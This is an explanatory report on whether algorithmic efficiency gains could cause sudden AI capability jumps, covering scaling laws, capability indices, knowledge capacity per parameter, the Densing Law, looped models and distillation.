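# Do gains in algorithmic efficiency cause sudden jumps in AI capability, and could they lead to superintelligence?

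## What is algorithmic efficiency, and how could it produce a jump?

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. A company that wants a stronger model can buy more chips and run them for longer, or find better methods, such as a new network design or cleaner training data. Most progress in language models has come from a mix of the two, but they can advance at very different speeds. New chips need factories, power and a lot of money, whereas a laboratory that finds a better method can apply it to all the hardware it already owns.

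The research organisation Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that fast progress in methods could let leading laboratories build human-level AI with much less computation than today's methods need, and that other groups could follow soon afterwards. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the search for better methods, with each improvement speeding up the next. They think this process could reach superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) on roughly the hardware that exists at the time. Sceptics reply that many of the largest gains in method only became apparent in ever larger training runs, so hardware would still limit the pace of progress.

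### Parameters, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of each next word (or fragment of a word) with the one that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

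Laboratories also use compute to test ideas before committing to a large training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) distinguishes this experiment compute from training compute. A shortage of experiment compute can slow the search for better methods even when researchers have plenty of ideas.

The usual score for pretraining, the first stage of training, is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text on average. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word is −ln(0.9), or about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 12 is equivalent to choosing evenly among twelve words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as the training of a compressor or, equivalently,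 a predictor, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. He regards the pretraining loss as key to understanding how AI advances. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but adds that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

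Loss falls with training compute in a fairly regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. A simple one is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The exponent a says how quickly it shrinks. (Fuller versions split the reducible part in two, with one term for parameters and another for the quantity of data.)

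### What a saving buys

People use the word "efficiency" for at least three different savings: less compute to train a model, fewer parameters to hold a skill, and a lower cost to run the model. These often come together, but a developer can also train a small model for an unusually long time, which lowers the cost of running it but not the compute needed to train it. Running cost also depends on how long a model works on a problem, and working longer often improves the result. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability, and even how fast frontier AI appears to advance.

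The standard measure of algorithmic efficiency in training is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a multiplier of about 3.

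Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains made since a reference date. In Davidson's example, the company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model as good as one that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. It could instead have trained a model of the old standard for a third of the price, roughly as followers do when they catch up with a leader. A company at the frontier will usually spend the saving on a stronger model. In a real example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

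If a method multiplies effective compute by M, it multiplies the reducible loss by M^(−a). The table shows the effect for an illustrative model with a = 0.05, an irreducible loss of 1.5 and a reducible loss of 1.0 before the improvement.

| Compute multiplier | Reducible loss | Cut in reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old method) | 1.00 | – | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | 2.45 | 11.5 |
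| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% | 2.29 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 | 7.4 |

So even a tenfold saving cuts the reducible loss by only 11%. With an exponent this small, halving that loss takes a multiplier of about a million. We can't tell from the formula whether an 11% cut matters in practice, because it contains no measure of what the model can do.

The multiplier can vary with the size of the run. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. For such a method, a single multiplier is meaningless without the size of the run.

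The term "algorithmic efficiency" is also slightly misleading, because it also covers gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes and old and new text collections. At the largest scale they tested, better data had contributed more to efficiency than better recipes.

Some techniques reduce the compute needed to train a model but can't turn the saved compute into a much more capable one. Distillation, for example, trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This saving of thirtyfold or more leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and training the student with as much compute as the teacher would not make it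 much more capable than the teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly criticizes official compute counts, which often leave out the compute used for distillation and synthetic data.

### Putting capability on one scale

To say that capability jumped, one needs a scale for it, and single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) make poor scales. A weak model and a hopeless one both score near zero; a good model and a superb one both score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks together. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

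score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute.

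The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the running version of this method and includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Because benchmarks have different slopes, the same gain on the index can raise their scores by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Anthropic has an internal version that uses both internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

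Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on the index and GPT-5 at 150, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. The spacing is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point rise should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this, and I think any defender of the index has to accept its main point, that the equal spacing comes from choosing a logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

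The essay also acknowledges that the choice affects the details more than the overall pattern, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. It is therefore fairly safe to say which model is better, but a claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the curve.

Measuring capability with a single number is also a choice. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than it predicted on one that uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four numbers instead of one.

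With those cautions, the index can be used to estimate roughly how much capability a multiplier adds. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and they estimated the slope from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. On their average slope, a tenfold multiplier adds about 0.39 of their original units, a bit over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The slopes of the individual families give 0.28 to 0.46. In the illustration above, the same tenfold saving cut the reducible loss by 11%. The two figures measure the gain on different scales, and neither scale gives its "real" size.

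### Three things people call a jump

A capability jump is a rise well above the earlier trend, and people use the phrase for three different events.

One kind of jump is a step, in which a new model is far more capable than the trend in earlier models predicts. Progress may then continue at the old rate. A laboratory could produce a step if it discovered a method that greatly increased efficiency after one training run and used it in the next. It could also produce one by saving up ten small improvements for a single release.

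Another is a lasting steepening of the trend, which would happen if better methods began to arrive faster or if the laboratory found a new line of improvement. For example, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A step and a steepening can also happen together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), separate trend lines for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, showed both a one-off rise and a slope two to three times steeper on three of four measures. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure best.

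It takes time to distinguish a real change in the trend from noise. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting such changes. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations, on average, when nothing had changed.

The last kind of jump, in which a task goes quickly from failed to solved, can happen without a step or bend. On a benchmark with a steep slope, such as ARC-AGI, a model needs to gain only about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Someone who watches only the steep benchmark will see a sudden new ability, even though the index shows an ordinary year or so of progress.

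### The claims inside the question

The idea that efficiency could carry AI suddenly to superintelligence bundles together several claims:

- Small models can hold a great deal of capability, so today's models waste much of their size and compute.
- The gains in efficiency arrive in lumps.
- Gains in loss turn into gains in ability.
- Gains in ability speed up the search for further gains.

Each of these can be true without the next. Even if a model could match today's largest models at a hundredth of their size, developers might get there through hundreds of small refinements over a decade, with no sudden jump.

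A sudden drop in loss might do little for the abilities people care about. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). That is still ten points above GPT-4o, which had a higher loss, so lower loss seems to improve ability when the later training is similar. But loss is only one of several inputs, and a laboratory can make a large gain in ability without changing it.

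More capable AI models won't necessarily bring the next improvement sooner. Even if they are excellent researchers, they may have to wait for compute to run experiments, or the remaining ideas may get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them. Economists model this balance with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

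Whether efficiency gains come in lumps also matters less for superintelligence than it seems. A laboratory could find one enormous improvement and then nothing comparable for years, which would produce a jump but not lead to superintelligence. Or efficiency could rise smoothly, with each gain making the next a little easier to find, and AI could reach superintelligence without a visible jump.

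## How much capability can a given number of parameters hold?

Developers keep matching the test scores of older models with far fewer parameters. How much further can models shrink, and could one a hundredth the size of today's largest match their abilities? Some researchers have measured how much information a network can store per parameter, and storage seems to be within a small factor of a hard limit. Others have tracked how quickly the size needed for a given score has fallen, and found that test performance per parameter has risen roughly tenfold a year. These results appear contradictory at first.

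### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of 100 takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the knowledge in a network in bits. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a randomly chosen birth date (from 67,200 possible dates), birth city (from 200), university (from 300), degree subject (from 100) and employer (from 263). This comes to about 47 bits per person before counting the name. They wrote the facts out as short English biographies and trained small language models only on those. They then calculated the fewest bits each model must have stored, based on how well it predicted the facts.

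The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which is very roughly 25 parameters per person. This rate hardly changed with the width or depth of the network, the number of people or the style of the biographies. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but that comparison depends on a guess about how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain.

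Developers often shrink a finished model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. Rounding the parameters to 8-bit integers lost none of these models' knowledge. Rounding to 4-bit integers halved the memory again but cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, which lost about two-thirds of the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and a better one might lose less. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, and these models already stored 2 bits in each, so no future method can store random facts more than four times as densely in the same memory.

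Models trained on ordinary web text probably store well under 2 bits per parameter. A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach that figure, and with 100 exposures it stored only half as much. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each still appeared 100 times. Putting a source label, much like a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So better data could improve factual recall a good deal without any change to the network.

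Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random strings instead of language or facts. Each string had 64 tokens (a token is normally a word or part of one), each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. Because the strings follow no pattern, a model can predict them only by memorising them.

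Morris and colleagues used each trained model's predictions to work out how many bits it would need to encode its training strings. They subtracted this from the true number of bits in the strings to get the amount memorised. They then repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets until the amount memorised stopped rising, and took the plateau as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 doubled the memory but raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

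One likely reason for the gap between 2 and 3.6 is that the tasks differ. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to attach each fact to a name and produce it in sentences that varied, whereas the models of Morris and colleagues only had to reproduce exactly the strings they had seen. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels. The figure therefore varies nearly fivefold with the set-up. In all three experiments, though, capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which matters more here than the exact constant.

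### The Densing Law

Test performance per parameter has grown far faster than a fourfold ceiling would allow. To measure the growth, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a quantity called capability density, which compares a model's actual size with the size that one fixed recipe would need for the same score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train small reference models with the same recipe. Xiao and colleagues used six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for how the loss on correct test answers falls with more parameters and more data.
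2. Link loss to test scores. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so the team used larger models from its own MiniCPM family to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score.
3. Run both curves backwards. Given a model's score, find the loss that goes with it, and then the number of parameters at which a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would reach that loss. This number is the effective parameter size.
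4. Divide the effective size by the actual size. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

They applied this to 29 open base models (models that have been through pretraining only) and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. Later models such as Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the record-holders:

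ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the time in days. The slope A was about 0.0073, which means a doubling every 95 days. Their headline figure is a doubling every 3.3 months, which compounds to a factor of about 12 a year. (The 95-day figure gives 14.) The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, or a factor of about 11 a year.

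Xiao and colleagues also report that density began to grow faster. On MMLU alone, it doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and about every 95 days after. They chose the break point themselves and had few models from the earlier period, so this is fairly weak evidence of a lasting change.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate. The most obvious is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models for this reason, but they concede that many developers now mix similar material into pretraining, and that some models are "overoptimized towards benchmarks". Because scores rise slowly with size, a few undeserved points can greatly inflate a model's effective size. Another reason for doubt is that the team develops the MiniCPM models, which supplied the reference curve and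 one of the densest models on it.

Even if no score is inflated, density counts only parameters and ignores the compute used to train them. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, somewhat more than the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, ask whether the whole trend might come from training small models with ever more compute. That seems too strong, since cleaner data and better training methods surely contributed, but the saving in training compute could be much smaller than twelvefold.

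### Obscure facts at fixed size

If a parameter could hold twice as much of everything every few months, new small models should also know many more facts than old ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes questions such as what the capital of Norway is. In the hardest tier, a model must say what the Bolshaya Khopa river in Arkhangelsk flows into, or name a little-cited computer scientist's research field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors.

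Among 93 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Some of the models use mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each token. For these, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active at once. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert mixture of the same total size, even though the mixture used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

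To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = β0 + β1·log10(parameters) + β2·months

The coefficient β2 is the monthly gain at a fixed size. Under the Densing Law, effective size doubles every 3.5 months. In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 points and a doubling adds about 4.5, so β2 should be about 1.3 points a month. Li found 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

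Li's central estimate implies that knowledge per parameter grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the top of the interval implies about 1.8. Some improvement is therefore possible, but nothing close to a factor of 11.

This result is more trustworthy than its origins suggest. Li produced the first version in April 2026 with AI agents, in about four days and without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC then checked it and found serious faults. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, and noticed that the code did not score models the way the text described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

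However, the trend over time stayed flat in all their checks, including when they controlled for the developer and the model family, removed reasoning variants, and left out the models Li had used to sort the questions. The figures above come from Li's revised version, which has simpler scoring and drops 89 doubtful questions.

Li also applied the same kind of fit to scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

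| Benchmark | What it mostly tests | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | Obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | +1.99 |

At a given size, scores rose faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, but it is especially useful because Li did not help write the questions.

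### Can skills shrink when facts can't?

Li's explanation is that some of a model's parameters store facts, while others carry out procedures, such as parsing a sentence or solving an equation. Nobody can derive a fact like the founding year of an obscure museum from general principles. Even if a model can narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, it still needs about 9 bits to specify the right one. A procedure can be short and still cover endless cases, so better training may find ever more compact versions of it. On this view, the Densing Law applies to procedures but not to facts.

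The broad distinction between knowledge and reasoning holds up well, but tests don't separate the two cleanly. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its score on Li's factual questions in 18 of 30 comparisons, by 2.3 points on average across all 30. Reasoning can't add stored facts, so the test partly measures how well a model retrieves the facts it has. Reasoning benchmarks also measure more than reasoning. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and some of the rapid rise in scores at fixed model size probably comes from newer models working longer on each question rather than from more skill per parameter.

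Li's choice of questions also favours the thesis. Li removed any question that a model could answer by rule, then used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the rest into tiers. To catch ambiguous questions, Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller landmark had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. This filter is bound to strengthen the link between size and score, so the R² of 0.91 would probably be lower for facts in general. The flat time trend is less exposed to this bias because the filter takes no account of release dates.

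Refusals could also bias the trend. Newer models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and Li's revised scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. On one of the harder tiers, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If open models have moved in the same direction, knowledge has grown somewhat more than the flat trend suggests. It can't have grown much more, though, because the trend was also flat in the first version of the study, which penalised wrong answers and so favoured cautious models.

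A more serious problem is that the storage limit may not be what keeps the trend flat. At 9 bits each, 1,400 facts take up less than 13,000 bits, so a network with several thousand parameters could store the answers, leaving aside whatever it needs to understand the questions. Li's method works only because developers train on broadly similar web text and none of them trains a model specifically on obscure rivers. Newer models may recall no more than older ones of the same size because they have run out of room, or because nobody has tried to teach them more. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on repetition and junk text make the second explanation plausible. So although recall per parameter has barely improved in Li's data, larger improvements may still be possible.

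### Storing knowledge and using it

A controlled experiment can separate storage from reasoning more cleanly than any comparison of released models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that pass their input through the same layers several times, which adds steps of computation without adding parameters. If looping improved storage and reasoning equally, the distinction between facts and procedures would look doubtful.

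Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with invented biographies on networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters. With or without loops, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. The networks then had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, a task that needs very little knowledge but many steps. Every result wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock. At the hardest level, with up to 24 operations, a two-layer network got 7.5% right, while the same network with its layers looped six times got 78%. A twelve-layer network without loops, which does the same amount of computation as the looped network with about six times as many layer parameters, got 35%. Looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn questions that chain several facts together, such as who taught the instructor of a given person.

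The advantage carried over to larger models. Zhu and colleagues trained looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. The looped models needed only a third to a half as many parameters, but no less computation, because running a 2.6-billion-parameter network four times takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as running a 10-billion-parameter network once.

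The arithmetic task also shows why a limit on stored facts sets no known limit on reasoning. A complete multiplication table for numbers up to 23 has 529 entries of about 4.5 bits each, or 2,400 bits, which about 1,200 parameters could hold. An expression with 24 operations contains 25 numbers, and there are around 10^34 ways to choose them. No network could memorise all those answers, but one that has the table and a method for working through an expression doesn't need to. It is limited instead by the number of steps it can take, which loops or written-out reasoning can increase.

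Limited storage may even encourage models to learn general methods. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to predict unfamiliar text better. The paper mentions a theory that a model with no room left for separate passages has to learn patterns they share.

The experiments on bits per parameter don't establish how small a very capable reasoner could be, because nobody knows how to count the bits in skills like research, engineering or negotiation. The modular arithmetic results don't establish this either, since modular arithmetic is about as compressible as a skill gets. More complex skills might rest on a modest set of general methods that a small network could eventually hold. Or they might consist largely of hundreds of thousands of special cases and rules of thumb, each of which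 takes up storage much as a fact does.

### A small model that looks things up

A model that can search doesn't have to remember facts such as the year a museum was founded. Li treats search as a confounding factor because a model connected to a database could score well on the probes while storing almost nothing. Li also cites earlier research in which models answered questions about less popular subjects unreliably from memory, but did better when they could retrieve documents.

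In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called a model built on this principle a "cognitive core". It would have a few billion parameters, trade as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for capability, and rely on tools for what it lacks. In one of Karpathy's examples, the model hasn't memorised when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it vaguely recognises the name and can look up the date.

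The looped-model results make the idea more plausible, because they show reasoning improving while stored knowledge stays the same. The main uncertainty is how much a model must already know to search well. To look up William the Conqueror, for example, it has to recognise the name. A researcher who has never heard of a technique won't search for it, and may not notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another. Search is also slower than recall, and each retrieved document takes up part of the limited text that a model can work with at once.

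A cognitive core therefore needs some background knowledge, and its minimum size depends on how much. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold 6 billion bits of facts if it stored nothing else, but it needs some of that capacity for language and skills. The rest may be plenty for an outline of every major subject. Neither Li nor Zhu and colleagues tested the cognitive core idea by comparing a small model with a much larger one on long research tasks, with the same search tools for both.

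## What do distillation and compression show?

Developers already make small models out of large ones. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or shrink the trained network itself by storing its parameters at lower precision (quantisation) or removing some of them (pruning). The small model often keeps most of the large model's test scores, so the large one evidently had more parameters than it needed for those scores. This suggests an easy route to a jump in capability, but only if compression can create new abilities as well as pass on existing ones. The reasoning is that if 32 billion parameters can do most of what 671 billion do, then 671 billion parameters used just as efficiently ought to be far more capable than any existing model.

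### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer is training a network to recognise animals in photographs. The ordinary label for one picture is just "cat". In an example from *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a trained teacher model instead gives probabilities of 72% for cat, 20% for fox, 6% for dog and 2% for rabbit. The student model can also learn from these soft targets that this cat looks more like a fox than like a dog.

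The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training tries to reduce:

divergence = Σ p_T(k) · ln( p_T(k) / p_S(k) )

Here p_T(k) and p_S(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer k. The divergence is zero if they agree completely. Suppose a student gives "cat" the same 72% as the teacher but swaps the teacher's figures for fox and dog. Its loss on the label alone is −ln(0.72), or about 0.33, the same as for a student that matches the teacher perfectly. But its divergence is about 0.17, while the perfect match has a divergence of 0.

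For a language model, a soft target gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so it contains many thousands of probabilities where ordinary text supplies one token. But many companies don't release their models' probabilities, and the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the common alternative. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, the developer throws away the wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as if it were ordinary text.

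A student model trained this way learns only from the teacher's good solutions, but at test time it has to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts and training it to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

### What distillation saves

Distillation looks like a bargain as long as nobody counts the cost of the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did count it. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

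L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d·L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c, d and f are also fitted constants. When the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

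If a good teacher model already exists, distillation reaches most levels of loss with less compute than ordinary training. The advantage disappears once the compute budget is large enough, and that threshold is higher for larger students. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always does at least as well.

According to an appendix, distillation saves about a quarter of the compute for a student model with 500 million parameters and about half for one with 10 billion, which means compute multipliers of roughly 1.3 and 2. The appendix lists these figures under the case that counts the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts the paper's main result, so they probably apply to the case where the teacher already exists.

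The law fitted by Busbridge and colleagues gives the student the same final loss as ordinary training would, if data is unlimited and the teacher is the best possible. A teacher can therefore help a small model reach its lowest possible loss sooner, but can't reduce that loss further. The law may not apply to reasoning, because the researchers mainly measured loss, and most of their models did little better than guessing on MMLU and school mathematics.

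### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Beyond a certain point, a better teacher makes the student worse, because g rises faster than L_T falls. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues prove that it can happen in a simplified setting where a model is a weighted sum of fixed components and the total size of the weights is limited.

For example, suppose the true pattern has four components, each with a weight of 1, and the squares of a model's weights can add up to at most 1. The student has only one component. A teacher with only that component gives it a weight of 1, which the student copies. A better teacher with all four components gives each a weight of 0.5 to stay within the limit, so the student copies 0.5 where the correct weight is 1. The teacher's error falls from 1.73 to 1, while the student's rises from 1.73 to 1.80.

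*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size in experiments with models below 3 billion parameters. Busbridge and colleagues regard this as a special case, because a teacher can also become too good for its student without being larger, if it is trained on more data.

Earlier studies reported a capacity gap in written reasoning too, with small students learning less from strong teachers' long reasoning than from simpler examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated one of these studies and found that most students scored worse on five mathematics benchmarks after distillation than before it. The students were recent models already trained heavily in mathematics, so the teacher's solutions may have disrupted their existing skills.

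Kajitsuka and colleagues then switched to 15 tasks on which the teachers were much better than the students, and distillation usually helped. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. When they compared a teacher that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly, signs appeared in only 2 of 10. If one teacher was far better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, but they suggest that developers should usually choose the stronger teacher.

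*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, from July 2026, reports that the capacity gap also affects on-policy distillation, and that damping extreme training signals reduces it. Developers can also distil in stages, through a model of intermediate size. The capacity gap therefore makes it harder to pass ability down to smaller models, but doesn't prevent it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made the smaller models by training existing open models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on them. To test whether a 32-billion-parameter model needed to learn from R1, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for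 more than 10,000 steps.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics contest, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier contest problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
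| Direct reinforcement learning, 32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student model reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of its scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached only 59% of R1's AIME score. The smallest student model easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming, which is consistent with factual knowledge needing more parameters than mathematical procedures.

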